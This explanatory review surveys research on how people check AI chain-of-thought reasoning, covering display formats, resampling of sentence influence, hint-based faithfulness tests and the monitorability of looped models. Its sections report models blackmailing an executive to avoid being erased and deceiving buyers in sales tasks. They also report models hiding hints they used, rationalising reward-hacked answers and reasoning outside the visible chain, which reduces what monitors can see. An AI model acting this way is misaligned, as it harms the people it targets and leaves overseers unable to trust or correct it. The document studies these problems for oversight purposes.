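| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. The three did not differ significantly from each other, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

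The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average. The same student would have scored only 50% on error verifiability. The interactive formats may have made students more suspicious in general, and with only one correct solution per student, the study couldn't reliably show whether those students also rejected more correct solutions. The second column is more convincing, because general suspicion wouldn't help a student find which of four to seven steps was wrong.

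Zhou and colleagues also report identical overall test statistics for accuracy, step-finding and time. This is very unlikely to be correct, and at least two of the three figures are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons with plain text have different statistics and support the main finding.

Most of the improvement came without a graph. Interactive text accounts for about 7 of the 12 points gained in the first column and 13 of the 19 in the second. The researchers changed the colours, the list of key numbers and the step-by-step display together, so any of them could have been responsible. The list also changes more than the layout, because it gives readers a second copy of the facts to check against.

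### Easier to use, but no better for checking

A redesigned chain does not always help. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write steps that readers could check one at a time. Each step included its goal, the facts it relied on and its result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, or correct it and have the model redo the rest.

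Participants checked four solutions from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong. The analysis covers 80 people, 37 who saw the new format and 43 who saw an ordinary chain of thought. People with the new format rated it higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, and 13 of the 37 correctly recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43. The differences in correct judgements and recognised mistakes could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the new format helped people check the solutions.

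One likely reason is that the new chains were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues had kept the content much the same. The mistakes were also the model's own. Llama gets about 95% of these questions right, so its errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The model also wrote a separate solution for each format, so the two groups didn't read the same reasoning.

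*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did keep the reasoning the same. It showed 18 people chains from DeepSeek-R1, either as raw text or in one of two charts that divided the chain into phases and summarised each one. With the charts, people described the model's strategy somewhat better, but they were no better at judging whether its answer was right. With the raw text, 17 of the 18 judged correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the two charts. The questions were easy, which left little room for improvement.

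A larger experiment found that the effect of a graph depends on the type of question. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 map the reasons for and against a conclusion, then showed the map to 204 people as text or as a graph. On verbal reasoning questions, graphs helped people match their trust to whether the answer was right, particularly on hard questions, but people found the graphs more tiring and less satisfying than text. On visual reasoning questions, graphs made people's trust less accurate, but people found them more engaging and helpful than text.

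In both cases people preferred the format that served them worse, which is a good reason to be cautious about studies that only collect ratings. But layout wasn't the only difference, because the graphs shortened each statement to a few words unless the reader hovered over it, so their readers had less to read.

### A tree that users can edit

Pang, Li and colleagues built Hippo (*Interactive Reasoning*, 2025), a program that turns a chain of thought into a tree while the user watches. DeepSeek-R1 writes the chain, and GPT-4o divides it into topics and subtopics. If someone asks where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beaches, with quieter beaches underneath. The user can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate topics and subtopics. When the chain raises something only the user knows, such as their budget, Hippo pauses for the user to enter it. The model then writes its answer from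 the edited chain.

The branches are topics from a single chain, and the model wrote each one with the earlier ones in its context. They can look like separate attempts at the question, but agreement between five branches is much weaker evidence for an answer than agreement between five separate samples.

Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain-text version, both editable, on two dilemmas. One was about whether to step in when ageing parents can't manage their money, and the other was about a friend who keeps taking your food without asking. The table shows their average ratings out of 7.

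| What people rated | Editable text | Hippo | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |
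| Willingness to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | No |

The dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether people were right to feel more confident.

Some participants doubted that the effort was worthwhile. An early version of Hippo asked for confirmation at every box, which took so much attention that the researchers kept only the questions that needed the user's input. Even then, one participant said being asked to confirm so often made them feel "that the model is not that good". Another thought that reading so much of the reasoning might not be practical every time.

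People rarely edited a box unless Hippo showed them a question, so the questions may have done more than the tree to make them feel in control and aware of assumptions. Adding the same questions to the plain-text version would have helped separate the effect of the questions from that of the tree.

### Mistakes that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which mistakes people notice in an ordinary written chain of thought. Each of 800 people read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. The researchers started with chains that had passed checks for errors, left some unchanged, and planted one mistake in each of the others by removing an important step, contradicting an earlier step or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

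The table shows how many people said yes. A "right" verdict is one that matches the label in the collection the scenarios came from.

| Type of chain | Verdict was right | Verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted mistake | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, even in chains where the researchers had planted none. This is fairly reasonable, since a chain that ends in a wrong verdict has arguably gone wrong somewhere. But people were not much better at telling flawed chains from sound ones when the verdict was wrong. For contradictions, the gap in reporting rates between flawed and sound chains was 55 points, compared with 51 when the verdict was right.

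The researchers also varied the tone, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in some chains and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed. These rates seem to include the chains without a planted mistake, so people who read a confident tone may have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more real errors.

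Missing steps were the hardest mistake to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common one in chains that six current models wrote for themselves. The wrong answer in the tablet example comes from a missing step. A graph of that chain would join 48 and 8 to 6 and would look correct, because the chain leaves out the first tablet. A second chain that listed the doses would include the first tablet.

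This suggests that a better layout and an additional chain help with different mistakes. A better layout makes the written steps easier to follow, while another chain can supply something the first left out. The experiments with redrawn chains don't settle this. The study by Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among its nine kinds of mistake, but the formats did not differ significantly for any single kind.

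### Adding automatic error checks

Software can also look for mistakes and mark them on the display. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that splits a chain into sentences and works out which ones depend on which. It checks factual claims by searching the web. To check logic, it translates a step into formal statements and uses a program called a solver to test whether the step follows from the earlier ones.

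Suppose a chain says the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The launch was in 1990, so ReasonDiag should mark the date as a factual error. The subtraction is valid, but it would have a red outline to show the reader that it relies on a wrong date.

The researchers tested the checks on 13 chains in which people had marked the errors. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained errors. GPT-5, when simply asked to check each sentence, found fewer errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms (43% of the sentences it flagged contained errors). Wrongly flagging an early step can cause ReasonDiag to flag later steps that depend on it, and this accounted for 44% of its false alarms.

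Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two chains and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The study had no plain-text group for comparison. Some participants found the display cluttered, and one said that with many crossing lines it was impossible to tell "which node connects to which".

One participant found a path that the model had abandoned on a question about which New York Yankees baseball player had the most walks in 1977. The model had gathered facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped him without comparing him with other candidates. Redrawing a chain can therefore reveal alternatives, but only ones that the model wrote down.

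Many users can't see the full chain. According to the same researchers, in March 2026 the apps from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed only a summary of the reasoning, while those from DeepSeek and Qwen showed all of it. A tree drawn from a summary can't include a branch that the summary leaves out.

### Separating layout from alternatives

The 12-point difference between plain text and the graph is larger than the gain from three advisers in the income task or from debate in the COVID-19 study. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the effect of layout can be large enough to be mistaken for a benefit of seeing several paths. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their grid with a single analysis, for example, the layout and the reading time changed along with the number of paths.

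A fairer experiment would give some people two different solutions and others one solution with a paraphrase of it. Both groups would have the same layout, amount of text and reading time. The wording would be equally confident, and half of the answers would be right, so that general suspicion wouldn't look like skill at spotting errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) takes one of these precautions by rotating correct and faulty chains among its formats. If people who saw two different solutions still judged the answers better, the most likely reason would be seeing a different second solution.

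## Restarting a chain of thought from the middle

Readers have to guess which sentences in a chain of thought affected the answer, however the chain is displayed. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can do this. They showed 80 people chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on simple maths problems. In each chain, they marked a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change the target. People were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

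The right answer on the test could be surprising. In a problem about a runner, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although an earlier sentence gave the length of a sprint. The test was about what the model wrote next, not its final answer, so people could fail it and still follow the solution. But if readers can't tell from the text which sentences influenced others, researchers have to measure the influence by cutting the chain and having the model write the rest again many times.

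### Keeping a sentence or replacing it

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a sentence in a finished chain.
2. Cut the chain just after that sentence and have the model write 100 new continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. Cut the chain just before the sentence and generate another 100. The model now writes something else in its place.
4. Discard any continuation from step 3 in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, as judged by a program that compares meanings.
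5. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The influence of sentence $S$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[p(A'_S\mid T\not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A_S)\bigr]=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $T$ is the replacement sentence, $q(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ when the sentence is replaced, and $p(a)$ is the share when it is kept.

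Suppose the chain in the tablet example includes the sentence "I can divide the total time by eight." With invented results, and no discarded continuations, the two groups might look like this:

| | Ended in 6 | Ended in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence kept** | 90 | 10 |
| **Sentence replaced** | 40 | 60 |

The influence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the second row were 88 and 12, it would be 0.002. Two groups of 100 drawn under identical conditions would differ by about 0.01 on average, so 0.002 is no evidence of influence. The measure doesn't show which answer the sentence favours, so a checker needs the counts as well.

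Bogdan and colleagues used the method on 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One question asks how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first worked toward an answer of 20. But the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110), so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Stopping the chain there and asking for an immediate answer would miss the effect of sentence 13, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across the 20 chains, sentences that made or reconsidered a plan generally had more influence than sentences that did calculations.

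A hundred continuations still leave a lot of noise. If the true rate of an answer is 50% in both groups, the measured rates will differ by 14 points or more about one time in twenty. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so about seven per chain could show a gap that large by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated up to 1,000 continuations at every token and found that most of the apparent jumps smoothed out, leaving a few sharp changes. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

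### Stated reasons for blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied the method to a test scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns that the firm will erase it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

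The chains include statements such as "My primary goal is survival." Removing such a statement once is not a reliable test, because the model may restate the idea later. The researchers looked for the most similar sentence in the new text, cut the chain there and restarted it, repeating this until nothing similar came back. They call the number of rounds an idea lasts its resilience. Plans for blackmail were hard to remove this way. Statements about survival lasted only about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type.

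The researchers then measured influence using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Statements about survival scored about 0.001 to 0.003, similar to the change from 90 to 88 in the tablet example. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Before this correction, all types of sentence had looked about equally influential.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are rationalisations and have little effect on the decision. However, removing them from the chain leaves the motive in the prompt, which tells Alex to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model could also act on a motive it never writes down. The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a part. Plans score high partly because a chain that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat.

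### Hand-written edits

A simpler way to test a chain is to edit it by hand and see whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of several kinds, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. They compared this with resampling, in which the model wrote many possible next sentences at the same point and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

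Hand-written sentences and sentences copied from other chains had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion. The whistleblowing scenario was a similar test, and the last row comes from maths problems.

| Scenario | Hand-written, no effect | Resampled, no effect | Hand-written, plan changed | Resampled, plan changed |
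|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Maths | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, both kinds of sentence changed the plan about equally often, but not always for the better. After the hand-written sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one chain moved from Kyle's passcode to ways of exploiting his affair. Changes like this help explain how an edit can often change the plan and still have little effect on the overall rate of blackmail.

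In maths, resampled sentences more often had no immediate effect, so the advantage of resampling may not extend beyond decisions like these. Even so, if an auditor inserts a hand-written objection and the outcome doesn't change, the chain may still influence the outcome.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Sometimes no single sentence in a chain of thought determines the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the hint, generated 100 continuations, and repeated this with longer and longer openings.

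The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as the opening got longer. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint. An auditor looking for one decisive false statement would probably not find one.

The researchers also studied how Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose whether to interview job applicants. They gave it eight résumés under different names and generated 500 chains for each version. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences like "the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, sentences mentioning that the applicant spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

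A sentence's effect doesn't always match its apparent meaning. "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by about one percentage point for four of the résumés. This could be noise, but it could also be real, because the method compares the sentence with what the model would otherwise have written, which might have been more damaging. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no influence, even though 99% of the chains containing it ended in a rejection, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

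The chains almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender as a reason. But when the researchers compared names typical of Black women and white men, differences in which sentences appeared in the chains accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Resampling could help an auditor see how a bias enters a decision even when the model doesn't state it.

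### Comparing answers from each stopping point

In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) restart a chain of thought to check its final answer. They split the chain wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" suggests a new line of thought. The model then continues from the end of each part, and the most common answer among the continuations replaces the original one. In one example, the original answer was 50, but the most common answer among the continuations was 96, which was correct.

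The researchers tested seven open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics exams. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points on the 2024 exam and 10 on the 2025 exam. Each exam has 30 questions, so the largest gains were four and three questions. Two results got worse, one of them by two questions. The researchers report that they never saw a case where the original answer was right and the most common one was wrong, but accuracy could only have dropped if there were such cases.

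They measured disagreement between the continuations with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in answer $a$. Entropy is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. For every model, average entropy was lower on questions where the original answer was right. Hammoud and colleagues suggest showing users this figure as a guide to whether an answer is correct. But a difference in averages doesn't show how many wrong answers would come with high agreement, which is what a user needs to know.

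Like the branches in Hippo, the continuations share earlier text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate attempts. Hammoud and colleagues did not compare their method with majority voting over complete chains, so restarting from the middle may be no better than starting again.

Some of the gains may have arisen simply because the continuations had more room to finish. Each request could produce up to 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation that began 6,000 tokens into a chain could reach a total of more than 14,000, while the original chain had to stop at 8,192.

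### Starting again with the same budget

Bulut (2026) argues in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that this effect can explain many apparent turning points. Suppose a problem takes about 3,000 tokens to solve, and each continuation is limited to 1,000. A continuation that starts after 1,500 tokens reaches the limit before the model can finish, while one that starts after 2,500 leaves enough tokens. The success rate jumps between those two points even if the model had no special insight there.

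The control is to start again from the question with the same total budget. If a continuation has a budget of $B$ tokens and begins after $t$ tokens, the fresh attempt gets $t+B$. The advantage of keeping the existing text is

$$\text{adv}(t)=\hat p(t;B)-\hat R(t+B)$$

where $\hat p$ is the success rate of the continuations and $\hat R$ is the success rate of fresh attempts. In the example, continuations from the cut at 2,500 tokens should be compared with fresh attempts of 3,500 tokens. If both succeed 75% of the time, the existing text gives no advantage.

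Bulut tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 maths problems each. A cut in the reasoning counted as a real turning point only if at least three of four continuations from it were right, the success lasted until the next cut, and the advantage over a fresh start was at least 50 points. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem met all these criteria. Two others met the 50-point margin, but a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens could already solve those problems.

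Turning points may be more common than one in 178. Bulut classed 84 of the combinations as unsolved and 43 as solved almost from the first tokens, so a turning point in the middle was a realistic possibility in only 51. The 50-point margin is also strict, and lowering it to 25 points raised the number that passed from three to seven.

The existing text still helped. On 13 problems, Ministral's continuations succeeded reliably only from the last cut, which was too late to count under the main rules. Bulut could exactly match the budgets for continuing and starting again on nine of these problems, and continuing did better on all nine, by a median of 31 points. But fresh attempts of up to 8,192 tokens reached the 75% success threshold on 11 of the 13, so the existing text mostly saved tokens and rarely led to answers that a new attempt could not reach.

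The criticism applies less to the blackmail study, because Macar and colleagues compared continuations that started from almost the same point in the chain, with and without a particular sentence. A difference in budget can't explain much of the gap in their results. But comparing it with new attempts from the beginning could change how we interpret the turn at sentence 13 in the binary-digits problem. Bogdan and colleagues had chosen problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so sentence 13 may have partly undone the harm from sentences 6 to 12. The comparison would show whether the model was more likely to solve the problem after sentence 13 than at the start.

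### What an auditor could do with the results

Resampling can show an auditor which stated reasons changed the outcome. It may also show that much of the chain came after the model had settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer often became stable in a single step, well before the end of the chain. Stopping at that step shortened chains by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found evidence that many later steps add text without affecting the answer, but it found that models do change their answers partway through on some harder tasks.

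A sentence in a chain of thought can help a reader check the answer even if it didn't affect that answer. For example, if a model has already settled on 7 tablets and then lists the doses, the patient can use the list to check the number.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge answers better when they can see how much each sentence mattered. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) came fairly close to testing this in *The Point of No Return*. They used resampling to find sentences that made a model more likely to deceive someone, by more than 30 percentage points, in tasks such as selling a used car with hidden defects. Crowdworkers then read extracts that either stopped just before one of these sentences or included it. A majority of the crowdworkers predicted deception for 26.1% of the shorter extracts and 78.7% of the longer ones.

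This shows that people can recognise such a sentence. However, all the extracts came from chains that ended in deception, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could tell deceptive chains from honest ones. Also, only 16% to 58% of deceptive chains contained such a sentence, depending on the model.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* uses six display formats and has participants identify the step that most directly leads to the answer. A similar study could show some participants the measured influence of each sentence and test whether this helps them reject wrong answers.

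The amount of computation is another obstacle. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences, with half the chain left to write on average, would take about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times as many as the original chain. Merrill and Srivastava reduced the work by searching for the sharpest change and testing only 14 or 15 points in each chain. Bigelow and colleagues found that testing fewer points and smoothing the results could cut the computation to an eighth with only a small increase in error, but smoothing didn't help at the largest turning points.

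An auditor also needs the full chain and a way to make the model continue from part of it. The resampling studies here all used models with publicly available weights, which allow both. An auditor who sees only a summary of the reasoning in a commercial app can't repeat the analysis, so the company would have to run it or give the auditor access.

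## Reasoning that a model does not write down

An auditor who reads the full chain of thought may still find no mention of something that changed the answer, such as the names on job applicants' résumés. To detect an omission like this, researchers have to change the question and see whether the answer changes, because closer reading doesn't reveal it.

### The hint test

In April 2025 Anthropic used this approach to measure how often chains leave out something that mattered. The method came from Turpin and colleagues, who had shown in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that chains can misrepresent the reason for an answer. It has three steps:

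1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Anthropic also tried more worrying hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned hints of this kind 41% of the time and R1 19%.

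Chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. When Anthropic trained Claude to make more use of its chain of thought on hard maths and coding problems, mentions of the hints became more common at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often justified the wrong answer instead. In one example, the question is which of red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A reader would probably take this for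 an ordinary mistake about nutrition.

These rates describe two models from early 2025, and there is no good way to update them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026. None of the three companies reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and the tests they do report differ. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that the chains of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are in some scenarios less faithful than those of an earlier model.

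Anthropic notes that its test is limited because the models could have answered the questions without writing out their reasoning. Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the models didn't need to write about it. They might find it harder to leave out their real reasons on a problem they can solve only by writing out the steps.

### Omissions on harder problems

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this idea on models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They sampled many chains with a particular fact in the prompt and many without it. If the model gives an answer with probability $p_1$ when the fact is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, and $p_1$ is larger, then the fact influenced at least this share of those answers:

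$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

In the tablet example, suppose the model answers 6 in 60% of runs, and in 90% when the patient adds that a friend bought 6. $R$ is then (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or one third. If the chains were a reliable guide, at least a third of those ending in 6 would acknowledge the friend's influence. The formula assumes that, in runs with the remark, the model would have reached 6 without being influenced by it at most 60% of the time.

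One of their tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis. The researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it could not have reached the diagnosis first and then produced reasoning to fit. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

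A doctor might have good reason to consider the patient's sex, and these diagnoses were correct. The omission therefore matters less for checking whether the diagnosis is right than for finding out what produced it.

Bürger and colleagues explain that a model can need its chain and still leave out an influence on its answer. For example, it might have to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but take the patient's age into account while producing a single token. They suspect, but didn't test, that chains reveal an influence reliably only when the model needs a long stretch of reasoning to deal with that influence in particular.

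### Ten chains with the same gap

Sampling more chains is an obvious response, but how much it helps depends on why the mentions are missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint affects a model's answers to a question. Suppose also that the model mentions the hint in 25% of its chains when it has an effect, and never otherwise. One chain with no mention lowers the probability that the hint had an effect only slightly, to

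$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5}=0.43$$

If each chain independently has a 25% chance of mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, ten chains with no mention lower the probability that the hint had an influence to 5%. But if the model always mentions influential hints on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, ten chains with no mention are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 43%. Anthropic's average of 25% fits either pattern. In the diagnosis task, acknowledgements were so rare that even ten chains would usually contain none.

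Agreement between the chains can make the gap harder to notice. With the friend's remark in the prompt, about nine chains in ten would end in 6, compared with six in ten without it. A patient who compared all ten would see the same division repeatedly and would probably feel surer of the answer, even though the friend's remark caused the extra agreement.

Ten chains from a prompt without the remark would be more useful. But the patient would only think to remove the remark if they already suspected it, and a prompt may contain dozens of details that could have mattered. The comparison also shows only that the remark influenced some of the answers, not whether it influenced any particular one, as Bürger and colleagues point out.

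### Recurrent depth

Besides leaving a hint out of its written reasoning, a model can do much of the work of solving a problem without writing it down. A language model produces each token by running a calculation through a stack of layers, each using the output of the one before. The number of steps in a row, called the depth, limits how far the model can reason before it has to write something. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, then reads it back as input for the next part of the problem.

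Looped transformers run some of their layers several times before choosing each token, a technique called recurrent depth. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes one that runs its middle layers three times for every token. An ordinary model might have to write "48 divided by 8" before it can add one for the first tablet, whereas a looped model might do both steps internally and write only 7.

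The company also released a research model that can run its layers an adjustable number of times. Without a chain of thought, the model could handle tasks that would take a person about 16 seconds if it ran the layers once. Running them three times raised this to about 37 seconds. With more loops, its written chains of thought became shorter but remained legible.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

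In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth, a technique that would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some experts saw Astra as a dangerous step towards models with opaque reasoning.

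Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's safety report on Astra, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It also describes the set of tasks that Astra can complete without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded". But OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the proposed explanation, that Astra is a looped transformer.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the critics that the company was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable, and warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki also co-wrote a 2025 position paper. That paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers measure and report how monitorable their models' chains of thought are. A Chinese article on the dispute, 华尔街见闻's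 *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, also cites Pachocki as saying that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, accepts that Astra's monitorability dropped, as OpenAI reported, but doubts that looping caused the drop and argues that nobody has shown it did. Better models make fewer mistakes, so they backtrack less and need to write out less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for writing less. This is a good reason not to treat a short chain as a sign of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't resolve the concern about Astra, because OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability itself.

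Experiments on small looped models give some support to both sides. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model's chain of thought both stated the deciding fact and used it to reach the answer. The table shows one model's stress-test results when the researchers doubled its loops.

| Type of task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
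| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Trends were weaker or different on other types of task. Looped models were not substantially harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth, so the looped design does not by itself make a chain of thought uninformative.

### How much models can do without writing

The British AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, the institute gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve.

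That is nearly a sevenfold increase. Tripling the loops in Thinking Machines Lab's research model increased its time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The tests and the models are too different for a firm conclusion, but if Pachocki is right about Astra's depth, something besides depth probably contributed to the increase.

OpenAI's November 2026 study of how training affects monitorability suggests other factors that might be involved. It used two proxies: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there when instructed to.

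The first proxy improved with some changes in architecture, but also with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any further training). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

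A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main goal of pretraining, so a developer could unintentionally reduce how much its models need to write. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same relationship and calls on all the leading companies to publish their figures.

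A model's control over its chain can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and with training on text that other models wrote. This complicates a more reassuring result from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models had little control over their chains, and even less after more post-training, the stage that normally includes reinforcement learning. By September, as Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI was reporting substantially more control in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that has this control doesn't necessarily use it to mislead anyone, but a chain that shows no problems is less reassuring when the model could have controlled what it shows.

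OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still write an informative one. But a user who receives only the answer to a 40-minute problem has no working to check. An explanation written afterwards would be weak evidence of what caused the answer, as would an argument written on request.

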